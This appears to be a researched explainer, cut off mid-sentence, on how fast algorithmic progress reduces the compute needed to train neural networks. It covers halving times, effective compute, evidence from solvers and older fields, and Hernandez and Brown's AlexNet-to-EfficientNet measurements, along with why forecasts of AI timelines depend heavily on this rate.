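# Forecasts of algorithmic progress in neural network training, and why the estimates differ

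## What algorithmic progress is and how its rate is expressed

In machine learning, algorithmic progress is the fall over time in the computation needed to train a neural network to a given level of performance. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and training is the calculation that sets those numbers from example data. If a research group needs four weeks to train a network, and a year later trains an equally good one on the same machine in two weeks, its methods have become twice as efficient.

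Algorithmic gains can come from a new network design, a better procedure for adjusting the parameters, or a better balance between network size and the amount of data. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence on general-purpose AI, counts algorithmic advances as one of three inputs to progress at the frontier, along with computation and data. One of its examples is that OpenAI likely trained its language model GPT-5 with less computation than GPT-4.5, yet GPT-5 scores higher on a range of standard tests.

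The rate of this progress matters most to forecasters. To predict when AI systems will reach some level of ability, they have to guess how much computation that level takes and how fast that requirement will fall.

### A curve that moves left

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations a training run performs, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). For language models, researchers commonly approximate it as $C \approx 6ND$, where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. Training a model with 10 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens therefore takes about $1.2 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP. GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about $10^{23}$ FLOP, and the largest runs have now likely passed $10^{26}$.

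More compute brings better performance, and does so regularly enough that researchers can fit a curve to it. They call such a curve a scaling law. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, start from a widely used version:

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here $L$ is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text. $E$ is the loss that remains however much the model is trained. The middle term is the error from the model's limited size, and the last term is the error from its limited data. These two terms shrink as the model and the dataset grow, but each doubling removes less error than the one before. Researchers estimate the constants $A$, $B$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ from trained models.

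Algorithmic progress can be shown on a graph of performance against training compute, with compute on a logarithmic scale. The curve rises to the right, and a better method shifts it to the left because every level of performance now takes less compute. *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (Amodei, 2025) illustrates this with made-up numbers in dollars. If a $10 million model solves 40% of important coding tasks and a $100 million model solves 60%, an innovation that doubles efficiency cuts the cost of the 40% model to $5 million and that of the 60% model to $50 million.

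The horizontal distance between the old curve and the new one is the efficiency gain. The vertical distance is the improvement that a developer gets by keeping the budget unchanged and using the better method. Both come from the same shift, which is why forecasters like to express everything in one currency, effective compute:

$$\text{effective compute} = \text{efficiency gain since a reference year} \times \text{training compute}$$

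If methods have become four times as efficient since 2020, a training run of $10^{24}$ FLOP has an effective compute of $4 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP in 2020 terms, because a developer using 2020 methods would have needed that much to match the result. Hernandez and Brown (2020), of OpenAI, compare this to adjusting dollars for inflation, except that a unit of compute achieves more over time rather than less.

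To measure how much less compute a newer algorithm needs, researchers have to choose a fixed point of comparison. This is easy in older parts of computer science. The difficulty of a sorting problem depends on the length of the list, so researchers can count the steps each algorithm needs for a list of a given length. Image recognition has no such natural scale, so Hernandez and Brown held performance constant instead. They took the score of a well-known older model and measured how much compute later models needed to reach it. A fixed score of this kind is called a performance threshold.

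The estimated rate of progress depends on the performance threshold chosen. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) explains that early models can reach an easy threshold with somewhat more compute, so better methods appear to have added little. On a hard threshold, early models might need an almost arbitrarily large amount of compute, so nearly all the progress is attributed to better methods. A halving time therefore always applies to a particular test and score, even when the person quoting it omits them. No threshold captures the progress made when new ideas first make a capability possible. Hernandez and Brown point out that such ideas may have reduced the compute required from an infeasible amount to a merely large one, but nobody can observe the size of that reduction because nobody ever achieved the capability without them.

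Using a single multiplier also assumes that the old and new curves are parallel. Cunningham, Althoff, Halperin and colleagues (2026) state this condition explicitly in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. Gundlach, Fogelson, Lynch and colleagues (2025) challenge it in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, with evidence that some innovations change a curve's slope as well as its position.

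With parallel curves the picture translates easily into equations. Ho and colleagues suppose that better methods act as if a model had more parameters and more data than it really has, and that both surpluses grow exponentially:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = N e^{\alpha'(Y-Y_0)}, \qquad D_{\text{eff}} = D e^{\beta'(Y-Y_0)}$$

$Y$ is the year of the model, $Y_0$ the reference year, and $\alpha'$ and $\beta'$ are the two rates of progress. Since compute is proportional to $N$ times $D$, the growth rates add up, and the doubling times combine as

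$$\frac{1}{T_C} = \frac{1}{T_N} + \frac{1}{T_D}$$

If effective parameters doubled every 24 months and effective data every 12, effective compute would double every 8.

### What the rate leaves out

Several other trends also make AI cheaper or better, and everyday talk about "falling AI costs" mixes them together.

Cheaper hardware does not count as algorithmic progress. A better chip can lower the dollar cost of a training run, but it doesn't change the number of operations (FLOP) the run needs. Hernandez and Brown set aside cost in dollars because it also depends on the hardware, how fully the developer uses it, and cloud infrastructure. In Amodei's example, the horizontal axis is money, so a new generation of chips shifts the curve left just as a new algorithm does. If the axis were FLOP, only the algorithm would shift it.

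Higher spending moves a developer further along the curve without shifting the curve itself. According to Amodei, companies respond to a gain in efficiency by spending more on training, because a better model is worth so much to them that they put the whole saving into a larger run. Training budgets can therefore rise even while the cost of a fixed result falls rapidly.

Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) uses the usual breakdown of yearly growth in effective compute, which is the product of growth in four factors: spending, operations per dollar, the length of training runs, and algorithmic progress. If a developer doubles its spending in one year, each dollar buys 1.5 times as many operations, and the training run lasts 1.2 times as long, training compute grows by a factor of 3.6. If methods also become three times as efficient, effective compute grows by a factor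 of 10.8.

Inference, which means running a finished model, has its own efficiency, separate from that of training. A developer pays for training once but pays for inference every time somebody uses the model. Amodei notes that an improvement in training usually also lowers the cost of running a model of given quality. But the price users pay also depends on hardware and the seller's pricing decisions, so a fall in price is poor evidence for a rate of algorithmic progress in training. The two kinds of efficiency have become harder to separate since developers began to build reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Such a model can reach a performance threshold partly because it uses more compute during inference, but a researcher who counts only training FLOP will record the whole improvement as a saving in training.

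*International AI Safety Report 2026* lists data separately from algorithms, but better training text lets a model reach a given score with less compute, so its effect looks exactly like that of a better algorithm. An essay in the newsletter of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, calls the two together "software progress" and considers "algorithmic progress" something of a misnomer. The essay also warns about distillation, in which developers train a small model on the output of a large one. The small model appears to need very little compute, mainly because the usual count omits the compute that went into the large one. Distillation also doesn't help a developer who already has the largest model to surpass it.

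Many published rates cover only part of training. Language models first go through pre-training, in which they learn from a huge body of general text, and then post-training, which shapes their behaviour and reasoning. Ho and colleagues' estimate covers only pre-training, so it excludes gains from later fine-tuning or from prompting a model to reason step by step.

### Halving times and annual factors

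Most studies report either a halving time or an annual factor. If the compute needed for a fixed result halves every $H$ months, then after $t$ months the requirement has fallen from $C_0$ to $C_0 \times 2^{-t/H}$. Over twelve months it falls by the annual factor

$$f = 2^{12/H}, \qquad \text{and in the other direction} \qquad H = \frac{12}{\log_2 f}$$

The halving time of the requirement is the same number as the doubling time of efficiency, and authors use whichever they prefer.

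| Halving time | Annual factor | Fall in compute needed after one year | Factor after six years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 months | 1.26x | 21% | 4x |
| 16 months | 1.68x | 41% | 23x |
| 9 months | 2.5x | 60% | 256x |
| 8 months | 2.8x | 65% | 512x |

Percentages cause some confusion. Erdil and Besiroglu convert a halving time of 16 months into efficiency growth of about 68% a year, which is the same rate as the table's 1.68x and its 41% annual fall in the compute needed. Growth of 200% a year means a factor of three, not two. Economists often use log points, where the annual factor is $e$ raised to the stated rate. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, takes 0.92 log points a year as a baseline, which is 2.5x a year, or a halving time of nine months.

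The last column of the table matters most because small differences in halving time compound. Halving times of 8 and 9 months imply compute requirements that differ by a factor of two after six years.

### Why a forecast depends so heavily on this number

Astral Codex Ten contrasts the 30% annual rate of algorithmic progress in Ajeya Cotra's 2020 Biological Anchors report, an influential model of AI timelines, with the 200% a year in later figures from Epoch AI. These rates multiply efficiency by 1.3 and 3 each year, respectively. After one year, the faster rate is ahead by a factor of 2.3, which is small next to the other uncertainties in any AI forecast. After six years, methods are about 5 times as efficient at the slower rate ($1.3^6 \approx 4.8$) and about 730 times as efficient at the faster one ($3^6 = 729$). A developer with the same chips and budget would then have about 150 times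 as much effective compute at the faster rate.

Timeline models of this kind come down to a division. Suppose some future system needs $K$ times the effective compute of today's largest run, that training compute grows by a factor $c$ each year, and that efficiency grows by a factor $f$. The waiting time in years is

$$T = \frac{\ln K}{\ln c + \ln f}$$

With $K$ at one million, the two rates give these dates:

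| Growth of training compute | Years to wait at 1.3x a year | Years to wait at 3x a year |
|---|---|---|
| 5x a year | 7.4 | 5.1 |
| 2x a year | 14.5 | 7.7 |
| none | 52.7 | 12.6 |

The top row is close to recent conditions, since *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the growth of training compute for the largest models at about 5x a year. While that lasts, using the wrong efficiency rate makes a forecast wrong by a couple of years. If chips, power or money run short, the same mistake makes it wrong by decades, because algorithmic progress then has to supply most of the growth.

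Nobody knows $K$, the compute a human-level system would need, and guesses differ by many orders of magnitude. But in the top row, at 3x a year, a tenfold error in $K$ moves the forecast date by only about ten months, while an error in the yearly rate compounds for as long as the forecast runs.

Efficiency is just as central to a more recent and rather different model, which Tadepalli used to examine whether AI systems that do AI research could set off a self-sustaining acceleration with no growth in compute or human staff. Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations, drawing values for the model's six uncertain inputs from plausible ranges. Knowing the rate of efficiency progress alone would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, compared with 24% for knowing all five other inputs together. The acceleration occurred in none of the simulations with the slowest fifth of efficiency rates and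 in 85% of those with the fastest fifth. This efficiency is mainly that of running models, so the figures do not apply directly to training. They do suggest that forecasters still depend on a rate of this kind, as they did in the models of 2020.

Those early forecasters chose a rate from only a few measurements. How well did their choices hold up once researchers had measured more, and why do the newer estimates still disagree, by as much as a factor of ten on Tadepalli's reading?

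## Evidence from older fields of computing

Before anyone measured algorithmic progress in neural network training, forecasters had to rely on evidence from fields where programmers had timed their software for decades. Katja Grace compiled the best-known collection, *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013), for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI.

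### Grace's survey

Grace looked at how fast algorithms had improved in six fields, counting chess and Go as one, because she wanted to know how fast AI might improve once intelligence came to depend on algorithms.

| Field | Rate of progress | How much came from algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| Boolean satisfiability, or SAT (finding true/false values that satisfy a logical formula) | Roughly 5–15% a year in competitions | Nearly all, since the competitions used similar computers |
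| Chess programs | About 50 points a year on the Elo rating scale, for four decades | About half, from very noisy estimates |
| Go programs | About one handicap stone a year, for three decades | About half |
| Factoring large numbers | The record grew by about 5.5 digits a year | Unclear |
| Physics simulations | Exponential growth in effective speed | About half |
| Mixed integer programming (planning problems in which some quantities must be whole numbers) | Speed roughly doubled every year | All, since the hardware stayed the same |
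| Machine learning | Steeply diminishing gains in percentage accuracy | No estimate |

From this, Grace concluded that algorithms had contributed 50 to 100 percent as much as hardware. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, later interpreted this as halving times of 13 to 36 months. The comparison makes most sense on a logarithmic scale. If hardware made a task 1,000 times faster, algorithms made it another 32 times faster at the low end of Grace's range and 1,000 times at the high end.

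For chess and Go, Grace estimated how many rating points a program gains when its computer doubles in speed, attributed that much of the improvement to hardware, and attributed the rest to software. The split depends on the estimate for a doubling, which was poor in chess. When the Swedish Chess Computer Association moved its ratings to faster machines in 2008, the change implied a gain of between 0 and 30 points for doubling the processor's speed, while people on chess forums put it at 60. If computers double in speed every two years, hardware accounts for 30 of the 50 points that chess programs gained each year at 60 points per doubling, but only 15 at 30 points per doubling. The method failed altogether in factoring, because researchers had also increased the processor time they used on record attempts about ten-thousandfold since 1990.

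SAT allows a cleaner test, because old solvers still run. In *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020) ran solvers from 1996–2003 on a computer from 2019, and solvers from 2016–2019 on a computer from 1999. With 15 minutes for each of 200 problems, the old solvers on the new machine solved between 71 and 93, and the new solvers on the old machine solved between 77 and 106. This fits Grace's finding that hardware and software contributed roughly equally. New solvers on the new machine solved at least 188. Fichte and colleagues caution that other problem sets or solvers might give a different result.

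Grace warned that many of her rates were probably too high to be typical, because people write about problems where progress has been fast. The physics figures came from a report that apparently aimed to win support for large simulations, and mixed integer programming had drawn attention because its solvers had improved so much. She put more trust in competitions, where the organisers choose the problems before anyone knows how much progress there will be.

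Her own SAT data show how much this matters. On 189 practical and handcrafted problems that appeared in two consecutive competitions, the best solving time fell by 19% a year. This is slightly faster than her summary figure for SAT, but it still means a halving time of more than three years, slower than anything in Christiano's range. She also reproduces formulas that one researcher had picked to illustrate the rapid progress of SAT solvers. The solving time for one formula fell from 1,805 seconds in 1994 to 0.01 seconds in 2001, though it is unclear how much of that came from faster computers.

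### Bixby's solver tests

The fastest progress in the older evidence comes from mixed integer programming. Companies and governments use it for decisions such as which factories to move or which coal mines to close, and they pay for good solvers, so there is a long series of commercial releases to compare. In *A Brief History of Linear and Mixed-Integer Programming Computation*, Bixby (2012) describes a test of twelve versions of the CPLEX solver released between 1991 and 2007. He ran them all on identical machines, using 1,892 problems from academic and industrial users, and stopped any run that reached 30,000 seconds, a little over eight hours.

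Bixby then compared each version with the next. For every problem that at least one of the two had solved, he divided the old version's time by the new version's, counting a failure as 30,000 seconds, and took the geometric mean of these ratios. He multiplied the means to get a total speed-up of more than 29,000 times. Gurobi, a newer solver, roughly matched the last of these CPLEX versions when it appeared in 2009 and became 16.2 times faster by 2012, which brings the total to about 470,000 times. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, plotted the series by release date and found that speed had doubled every 13 months for about two decades. Hardware improved by a factor of about 1,500 over the same period.

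Two of Hernandez and Brown's caveats concern the test itself. Bixby was chief executive of the company that sells Gurobi, so he had a reason to show large gains, which would bias the result upward if it had any effect. Fixed hardware and a published procedure reduce the scope for bias, but someone still has to choose the problems. According to Grace, the test set was what remained of a library of 2,791 problems after removing duplicates, a few problems that were too hard and many that were too easy. Koch, Berthold and colleagues (2022) explain in *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* that the more easy problems a tester discards, the larger the measured speed-up.

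The time limit, by contrast, makes the measured speedup too small. If an old solver would have needed ten years for a problem that a new one solves in 300 seconds, the true ratio is about a million, but the test stops the old solver at 30,000 seconds and records a ratio of 100. Old solvers hit the limit more often than new ones, so Hernandez and Brown call the overall estimate conservative.

Bixby's way of combining the steps probably matters more than either caveat. Koch and colleagues cite a direct comparison by Lodi of the first and last CPLEX versions in the series, which found a speed-up of 67.9 times on 1,734 problems that apparently came from much the same collection. Over sixteen years, that is a doubling about every 32 months, while a speed-up of 29,000 times is a doubling about every 13 months.

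A small example shows how such a gap can arise. Version 1 solves problem A in 100 seconds and fails on problem B. Version 2 solves A in 10 seconds and still fails on B. Version 3 also takes 10 seconds on A, but it solves B in 300. The first step counts only A, a gain of 10, because neither version solved B. The second step has no gain on A and a gain of 100 on B, so the geometric mean is again 10. The product of the two steps is 100. Comparing version 1 directly with version 3 gives gains of 10 on A and 100 on B, with a geometric mean of about 32. The step-by-step method leaves out a problem until some version solves it, so unsolved problems never lower the average. The direct method includes those problems but caps the gain it can measure on them. In Lodi's comparison the cap was severe, because the oldest version could solve only 15% of the problems within the time limit.

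Neither number is the true speed-up, because, as Koch and colleagues point out, a tester can produce any speed-up by adding problems that the old solver cannot handle and allowing more time. Their own study avoided this by treating those problems separately. On problems that solvers from around 2001 could also solve, algorithms had become about 50 times faster by 2020, doubling in speed roughly every three and a half years, while hardware had become about 20 times faster. They say this considerably understates progress, because it leaves out the many problems that only the new solvers can solve. The 13-month doubling time is therefore the fastest in a wide range of estimates, even for this one kind of software.

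The series is also less steady than its average suggests. Its largest step, a factor of more than ten, came in 1998, when the developers of CPLEX set out to put some thirty years of published theory into the product. That jump shows how fast a company can adopt existing research, but it is little evidence of how fast researchers produce it. Linear programming, a simpler type of problem in which no quantity has to be a whole number, shows the risk of extrapolating. According to Bixby, its algorithms became about 3,300 times faster between 1988 and 2004, and then essentially stopped improving. Koch and colleagues find a ninefold gain between about 2001 and 2020, but that is a doubling only every six years or so.

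### How unevenly algorithms improve

In 2010 a council of scientists advising the US president wrote that in many areas, gains from algorithms had vastly exceeded gains from faster processors. The council's data came from linear programming solvers. Sherry and Thompson (2021), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, asked whether the claim held for algorithms in general. They searched 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers and found 113 families of algorithms. A family includes all the known methods for solving one problem, such as sorting a list.

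Sherry and Thompson compared methods using formulas for how the number of steps grows with the size of the input, $n$, in the worst case, rather than by timing programs. A simple sorting method needs about $n^2$ steps and a better one about $n \log n$, so the gain from switching is larger for longer lists. For methods that search a dataset for the item closest to a given one, the total gain is 15 times for a hundred items and about 4 million times for a hundred million. These formulas ignore constant multipliers, which could in principle cancel the gain, but Sherry and Thompson reconstructed the full step counts for 65% of the families of methods and found nearly the same improvements.

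Around half of the families had improved little or not at all, while 14% had improved by more than 1,000% a year, usually because somebody had found a way around an exponentially growing number of steps. Between these groups, the results depend heavily on problem size:

| Problem size | Median improvement per year | The same as a halving time | Families that improved faster than hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
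| 1 thousand | 6% | 12 years | 18% |
| 1 million | 15% | 5 years | 30% |
| 1 billion | 28% | 2.8 years | 43% |

Even for the largest problems in the table, the median family improved more slowly than hardware. This is the best evidence that Grace's fields were favourable, because this dataset includes families whose problems textbook authors considered important, whether or not anyone had made progress on them.

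The median can miss practical gains, though, so it is not the corrected rate. Sherry and Thompson include only exact methods, which guarantee the right answer, and they count a change from one exponential method to another as no improvement, because large problems stay out of reach in the worst case. Mixed integer programming is still exponential in the worst case, so Bixby's entire gain would count as zero by this measure. Users still got answers much faster, because companies' actual problems are seldom the worst case. Some of the families with no progress may also have improved a good deal in practice. Others could not improve, because the known method was already the best possible.

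### What carries over to neural networks

Solvers have no training phase. Bixby and the SAT competitions timed how long finished programs took to run, which corresponds to inference in a neural network. The older rates of improvement can therefore serve as an analogy for gains in training efficiency but don't measure them directly.

Progress was also easier to measure in the older fields. An exact solver either finds the best answer or fails, so two solvers that succeed on the same problem have produced equally good answers. Neural networks give approximate answers, so researchers need a performance threshold to compare them.

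Game programs are closer to neural networks because they too improve gradually as they use more computation. Grace shows this for two Go programs that chose their moves by simulating many games to the end. The stronger program needed 64 simulated games per move to play about as well as the weaker one did with 1,024. If a simulated game takes the same amount of computation in both, the stronger program is 16 times as efficient at that level of play. Researchers later made the same comparison, at fixed performance, for neural networks. Each doubling of the simulations also added less strength than the one before, as in a scaling law.

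Even for exact solvers, new capabilities are hard to measure as speedups. When researchers published one very large linear programming problem in 2008, no existing code could solve it. A year later CPLEX solved it in 139 days, and a modern code on a larger machine now takes 16.5 hours. The later gain is a factor of about 200, but the change from unsolvable to solvable can't be expressed as a finite speedup. Koch and colleagues say that better algorithms usually make a problem solvable first, then algorithms and hardware speed it up together, and once it is easy, only hardware helps. A rate of progress measured on easy problems will therefore miss most of the contribution from algorithms, as will a rate measured at a low performance threshold for neural networks.

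Choosing fields with clear measures and visible progress also biases the estimates. Clear measures attract effort, so what researchers can score tends to improve faster than what they cannot, and developers tune their programs to the problems they know will appear in the test. Grace expected well-defined metrics to overstate the progress people care about for this reason. A forecaster who wants a rate for general intelligence, which nobody can score well, should expect it to be slower than the rate for a popular benchmark.

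It is harder to say how far to discount the older rates for this reason. Neural networks are also a prominent, well-funded field with popular benchmarks, and they use very large datasets, where Sherry and Thompson found the largest gains. The typical textbook algorithm's rate of improvement therefore probably underestimates progress in neural networks. The rate for mixed integer programming probably overestimates it, since Hernandez and Brown knew of no related field with more measured progress over the same period. Halving times between these two rates range from about one year to five or more, which is too wide a range to settle any forecast.

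Machine learning was the one field in Grace's survey that bore directly on the question, but she could give no halving time for it because researchers reported accuracy and seldom the computation used to reach it. Programs that analyse the grammar of sentences went from about 90% accuracy in 1992 to 93% in 2008, but these figures don't show how much less computation was needed to reach 90% by then. AI Impacts, a research group which summarises the survey online, notes that the findings stop in 2013 and that machine learning has since progressed much faster. Grace quotes an email from that year in which Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, describes the shock when one team cut the error rate in an image recognition contest to 15% while everyone else was at 25%. Hernandez and Brown later used the score of that team's network, AlexNet, as the fixed target for measuring training efficiency.

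## Retraining later models to match an old result

AlexNet became known for its results on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that researchers use to compare image classifiers. In May 2020 Hernandez and Brown published a measurement of how much less compute later networks needed to match AlexNet's performance. They found that the compute needed had fallen by a factor of 44 in seven years, halving every 16 months. Ajeya Cotra drew on the paper for her Biological Anchors report the same year.

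### From AlexNet to EfficientNet

The performance threshold was 79.1% top-5 accuracy, meaning the correct label had to be among the network's five best guesses for 79.1% of the test photographs. Hernandez and Brown got this score when they trained AlexNet themselves from open-source code. (AlexNet's inventors had reported 83.0%, possibly because they scored it differently.) They then trained fourteen later networks until each matched the 79.1% score. Most of the code came from the examples in PyTorch, a widely used software library, and they kept most of its suggested settings. For a fifteenth network, EfficientNet-b0, they used its developers' figures.

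To get the compute for each network, they multiplied the operations it spends on one image by the number of images in one pass through the training data (1.28 million) and by the number of passes it took to reach the threshold. Learning from an image takes about three times as many operations as classifying it. AlexNet classifies an image with 0.77 billion operations and took 90 passes, so its total is

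$$3 \times (0.77\times10^{9}) \times (1.28\times10^{6}) \times 90 \approx 2.7\times10^{17}\ \text{FLOP}$$

EfficientNet-b0 uses 0.39 billion operations per image and took 4 passes, for a total of $6.0\times10^{15}$ FLOP, 44 times less. The table below lists every network that held the record, with dates from OpenAI's *Algorithmic Efficiency SOTA Submissions*, a public list of these records.

| Network | Date | Operations to classify an image (billions) | Passes needed | Training compute (10¹⁵ FLOP) | Gain over AlexNet |
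|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | June 2012 | 0.77 | 90 | 266 | 1x |
| GoogLeNet | September 2014 | 2.00 | 8 | 61 | 4.3x |
| MobileNet | April 2017 | 0.57 | 11 | 24 | 11x |
| ShuffleNet | July 2017 | 0.14 | 24 | 13 | 21x |
| ShuffleNet v2 | June 2018 | 0.14 | 20 | 11 | 25x |
| EfficientNet-b0 | May 2019 | 0.39 | 4 | 6 | 44x |

The later models reduced training compute in different ways. GoogLeNet does 2.6 times as much work per image as AlexNet but needs only an eleventh as many passes through the training data. The two ShuffleNets still need 20 or more passes, but they do less than a fifth of AlexNet's work per image.

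The trend counts only networks that set a record for reaching AlexNet's accuracy with the least compute, and many good networks never did. VGG-11 ends up more accurate than AlexNet but needs 38% more compute to match it. ResNet-50, a much better classifier than either, cuts the compute needed by only a factor of 2.2, partly because it is larger than the task requires. When Hernandez and Brown shrank it to a more suitable size, its efficiency at this threshold roughly doubled. Some of the 44x improvement therefore comes from fitting the size of the network to an easy target.

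For comparison, Moore's law, taken as a doubling every two years, would have made hardware about 11 times as efficient over the same seven years. Hernandez and Brown discussed the 44x figure with researchers, most of whom found it surprisingly high.

### How much small choices matter

AlexNet was trained for 90 passes through the data but had already reached 78.8% accuracy after 62. The last 28 passes used almost a third of its compute and added 0.3 percentage points. Hernandez and Brown calculate that the overall gain would have been 30x if training had stopped at 62 passes. Later networks cross the threshold early in training, while they are still improving quickly, so they don't use this extra compute.

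The learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the network's parameters, had a larger effect. The standard schedule held it constant for 30 passes and then cut it by a factor of ten. Many networks crossed the threshold at pass 31, right after the cut. Hernandez and Brown replaced the sudden cuts with a gradual decline for every network except AlexNet. The networks' final accuracy hardly changed, but their measured efficiency often rose by a factor of 2 to 4.

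GoogLeNet needed 8 passes on the gradual schedule. If it was one of the networks that had needed 31 before the change, its earlier gain over AlexNet was about 1.1x instead of 4.3x. The same assumption lowers ShuffleNet v2's gain less, from 25x to about 16x, because it needed 20 passes even on the gradual schedule.

Hernandez and Brown made the change because developers tune a network for its final accuracy, so its default settings may be poor for reaching AlexNet's level quickly. Further tuning could only have improved the later networks' results. The AlexNet code they used also had a better starting procedure than the original, which makes the measured gain smaller. But AlexNet kept its old schedule, so some of the 44x may come from tuning only the later networks.

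They also counted only the final training run. EfficientNet's developers found its design partly through an automated search over many candidates, and the total excludes the compute used for that search.

The halving time is less sensitive to error than the total gain, because it depends on the gain's logarithm. Over seven years, a gain of 44x means a halving every 15.4 months, and 30x means one every 17.1 months. Even 11x, a quarter of the published gain, would mean one every 24 months. It is therefore hard to justify a halving time outside the range of about 15 to 24 months for image recognition at AlexNet's level, and the wide disagreement between estimates comes from other tasks.

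### From 17 months to 25 days

Hernandez and Brown made the same comparison wherever they could find enough information. The fifth column below shows each halving time recomputed from the gain and period they give, and the last column shows their stated halving time converted to an annual factor.

| Task and systems | Gain | Stated period | Stated halving time | Recomputed | Annual factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
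| Images: AlexNet to EfficientNet | 44x | 6 years | 16 months | 13 months | 1.7x |
| Images: ResNet-50 to EfficientNet | 10x | 4 years | 17 months | 14 months | 1.6x |
| Translation: Seq2Seq to Transformer | 61x | 3 years | 6 months | 6 months | 4x |
| Translation: GNMT to Transformer | 9x | 1 year | 4 months | 4 months | 8x |
| Go: AlphaGo Zero to AlphaZero | 8x | 1 year | 4 months | 4 months | 8x |
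| Dota 2: OpenAI Five to its rerun | 5x | 2 months | 25 days | 26 days | about 25,000x |

The figures within each image row are inconsistent with one another. In the first row, "6 years" looks like a slip, since the paper's abstract gives seven and the networks' dates are almost exactly seven years apart. A straight line through all six record-holders, with efficiency on a logarithmic scale, does give a doubling time of about 16 months.

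The ResNet-50 row, whose threshold is 92.9% top-5 accuracy, is harder to repair. Elsewhere in the paper, Hernandez and Brown compare the same two designs on inference, with the same tenfold gain, but they count a shorter period of three and a half years and get a halving time of 13 months. That period matches the publication dates, December 2015 and May 2019. The tenfold gain is also in doubt, because the compute figures OpenAI lists for the two networks differ by a factor of 23. Depending on which numbers are right, the halving time could be anywhere from 9 to 17 months. Hernandez and Brown were surprised at how closely the halving times at the two image thresholds agreed, and this eased their worry that the rate might depend on the threshold. The agreement was weaker than it looked, and later researchers found that the threshold does change the rate.

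Both translation rows reflect one invention, the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models. A Transformer matched Seq2Seq, a translation system from 2014, about 20% of the way through a training run of $3.3\times10^{18}$ FLOP, whereas Seq2Seq had taken $4.0\times10^{19}$. Seq2Seq was an ensemble, meaning it combined the outputs of several separately trained networks, and this raises its compute figure. The Transformer paper appeared nine months after the paper on GNMT, Google's translation system. Using that gap instead of a year would shorten the 4 months to just under 3.

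### Why nobody can extrapolate the Dota figure

OpenAI Five, a program that learned the five-against-five video game Dota 2 by playing against itself, beat the world champions in April 2019 after ten months of training. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes how the game's publisher kept changing the rules during those months while the team kept changing the network. More than twenty times, the team carried a partly trained network over into a new version instead of starting again. The run used about 770 petaflop/s-days (one is a day's work at $10^{15}$ operations a second). Afterwards the team trained a network from scratch with the final settings. It used about 150 petaflop/s-days and won over 98% of its games against the old one.

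The two runs ended with the same method, so the factor of five mostly reflects the extra compute used to discover that method during the first run. Berner and colleagues point out that they could train the second network only because of what they had learned from the first, so this saving was not available earlier.

The time between the championship match and the rerun is also unclear. Hernandez and Brown give it as two months, while OpenAI's summary of their paper gives three. A fivefold gain in three months is equivalent to 625x a year, and the same gain in two months to 15,625x. Halving the required compute every 25 days is equivalent to about 25,000x a year. If that continued for two years, training a champion-level Dota program would take about $10^{14}$ FLOP, a fiftieth of what EfficientNet-b0 needs to match AlexNet.

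Hernandez and Brown didn't propose any such extrapolation. They note that the Go and Dota figures come from single research groups over short periods, and say that these rates belong to a different regime from those for images and translation. They conclude only that Go would need just another 3x gain over the following five years, and Dota another 5x, to outpace image recognition.

Short windows give unreliable rates even within the AlexNet series. Between April and July 2017, the compute record fell by almost half in eleven weeks, a rate of about 19x a year. Over the previous 31 months, it had halved only every 23 months. Researchers also tend to calculate short-run rates just after an impressive result. The first system to achieve a result often uses more compute than it needs, so the first round of efficiency improvements brings large savings that nobody can repeat.

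Dollar costs are similarly erratic. Entrants in DAWNBench, a contest to train an image classifier to a fixed accuracy cheaply, cut the cost from $2,323 to $12.60 in under a year, a factor of 184. Dorner (2021), in *Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency*, notes that another early entry had cost $1,113, and measured from that entry the factor is 88.

The choice of tasks also pushes the rates up. Hernandez and Brown looked for benchmarks that had attracted a lot of interest and where everyone agreed progress had been large. They expected similar rates on similar tasks, but thought the same techniques might bring only small gains on something like reasoning, where progress was less obvious in 2020.

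A forecaster who read this one paper in 2020 could justify 1.7x a year from images or 4x to 8x a year from translation. Over six years, 1.7x a year compounds to about 23x, 4x to about 4,000x, and 8x to about 260,000x. The image estimate has much better evidence behind it, with seven years of data from many teams. Translation is closer to the language models that forecasters came to care about, but its estimate rests on essentially one data point.

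### Progress before the first success

Hernandez and Brown believe their method underestimates algorithmic progress because a fixed threshold misses the ideas that first make a capability possible, including any that AlexNet contributed.

They illustrate this with Go. DQN, a program from 2013, learned to play simple Atari games. Scaling it up until it played Go as well as AlphaGo, the first program to beat top professionals, could easily have taken 1,000 times AlphaGo's compute or more. Earlier still, the only method would have been to search all possible moves, and the saving relative to that is astronomical. They conclude that efficiency may often improve faster before a capability first appears than afterwards, and they suggest that new capabilities could add another 100x or more to the efficiency gain.

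This matters a lot for forecasts of human-level AI, because forecasters want to know how fast compute requirements are falling for something nobody has yet built. The direction of the bias seems right, but its size is a guess. Neither the 100x nor the 1,000x figure was measured, and both depend on how well one assumes the old method would have scaled. The worse it scales, the larger the apparent progress, until the number becomes meaningless. Hernandez and Brown accept this and recommend looking at the whole scaling curve in such cases. Gains of this kind may also come in rare jumps, which a steady annual rate would describe poorly.

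The same concern lies behind their estimate of effective compute. An earlier OpenAI analysis had found that the compute in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018. Over that period the AlexNet series gives a 25-fold gain in efficiency, and
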